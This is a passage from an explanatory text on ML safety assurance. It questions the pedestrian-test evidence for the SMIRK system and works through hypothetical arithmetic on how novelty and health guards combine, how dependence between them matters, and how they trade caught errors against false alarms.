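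The 50 pedestrian tests (25 scenarios and their variations) are too few to rule out failures at the rate seen in the images. Even if the tests were independent random encounters, a system that failed to brake 5.8% of the time would pass all 50 about one time in twenty. Only four of the original 25 scenarios included the construction worker.

Borg and colleagues argue that their evidence is sufficient for SMIRK's narrow conditions. The evidence strongly supports the claim that the autoencoder prevents braking for simple shapes in this simulator. The claim that SMIRK will detect pedestrians must rest on YOLO's accuracy, reduced by the correct detections that the autoencoder rejects.

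### Two guards, two kinds of error

A hypothetical example shows what a second kind of guard can add. Suppose a system makes 1,000 dangerous errors, 600 on novel inputs and 400 on familiar ones. A novelty guard catches 90% of the errors on novel inputs and 5% of those on familiar inputs. A health guard catches 20% of the errors on novel inputs and 80% of those on familiar inputs. The system takes a safe action if any guard raises an alarm.

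| Guards | Errors left, novel inputs | Errors left, familiar inputs | Total left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty guard | 60 | 380 | 440 |
| Health guard | 480 | 80 | 560 |
| Novelty and health guards | 48 | 76 | 124 |
| Two novelty guards | 6 | 361 | 367 |

The last two rows assume that the guards are independent within each group of errors. For example, the health guard catches 20% of the 60 novel errors that the novelty guard misses, which leaves 48. The novelty guard is the better single guard, but adding a second one helps much less than adding the health guard, because both novelty guards are weak on familiar inputs. Two novelty guards would do better than the mixed pair only if more than 91% of the errors were on novel inputs.

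An engineer who ignored the two groups would wrongly choose two novelty guards over the mixed pair. Overall, the novelty guard misses 44% of errors and the health guard misses 56%. Multiplying these rates gives an estimate of 246 remaining errors for the mixed pair and only 194 for two novelty guards.

### Dependence and false alarms

The guards may not be independent even within a group. If each guard still catches the same share of each group, the worst case is the greatest possible overlap between their misses, and the best case is the least possible overlap.

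| Guards | Best case | Independent | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty and health guards | 60 | 124 | 140 |
| Two novelty guards | 360 | 367 | 440 |

The mixed pair is better even if its guards' misses overlap as much as possible and the two novelty guards' misses overlap as little as possible. This conclusion requires reliable catch rates for each group, but no assumption about independence.

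A common cause can also lower the guards' catch rates. Suppose both guards run on one computer, which is down during a tenth of the errors in each group. Those 100 errors all get through. The mixed pair misses 12.4% of the other 900, so about 212 errors get through in total instead of 124. A third guard on the same computer could not bring the total below 100.

Each extra guard also adds false alarms. Suppose the system makes 99,000 safe predictions alongside the 1,000 dangerous errors, and the novelty guard raises a false alarm on 2% of the safe predictions and the health guard on 3%. If these alarms are independent, the two guards interrupt 4,891 safe predictions, or more than five for every error they catch. If the false alarms overlap as much as possible, the total is 2,970. Dependence between guards is therefore useful when it makes their false alarms overlap rather than their misses.

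If the system acted only when both guards raised an alarm, false alarms would fall to about 59, but the system would catch only 124 errors and miss 876. As a compromise, it could slow down when one guard raises an alarm and stop when both do, provided that slowing down makes most of the errors harmless.
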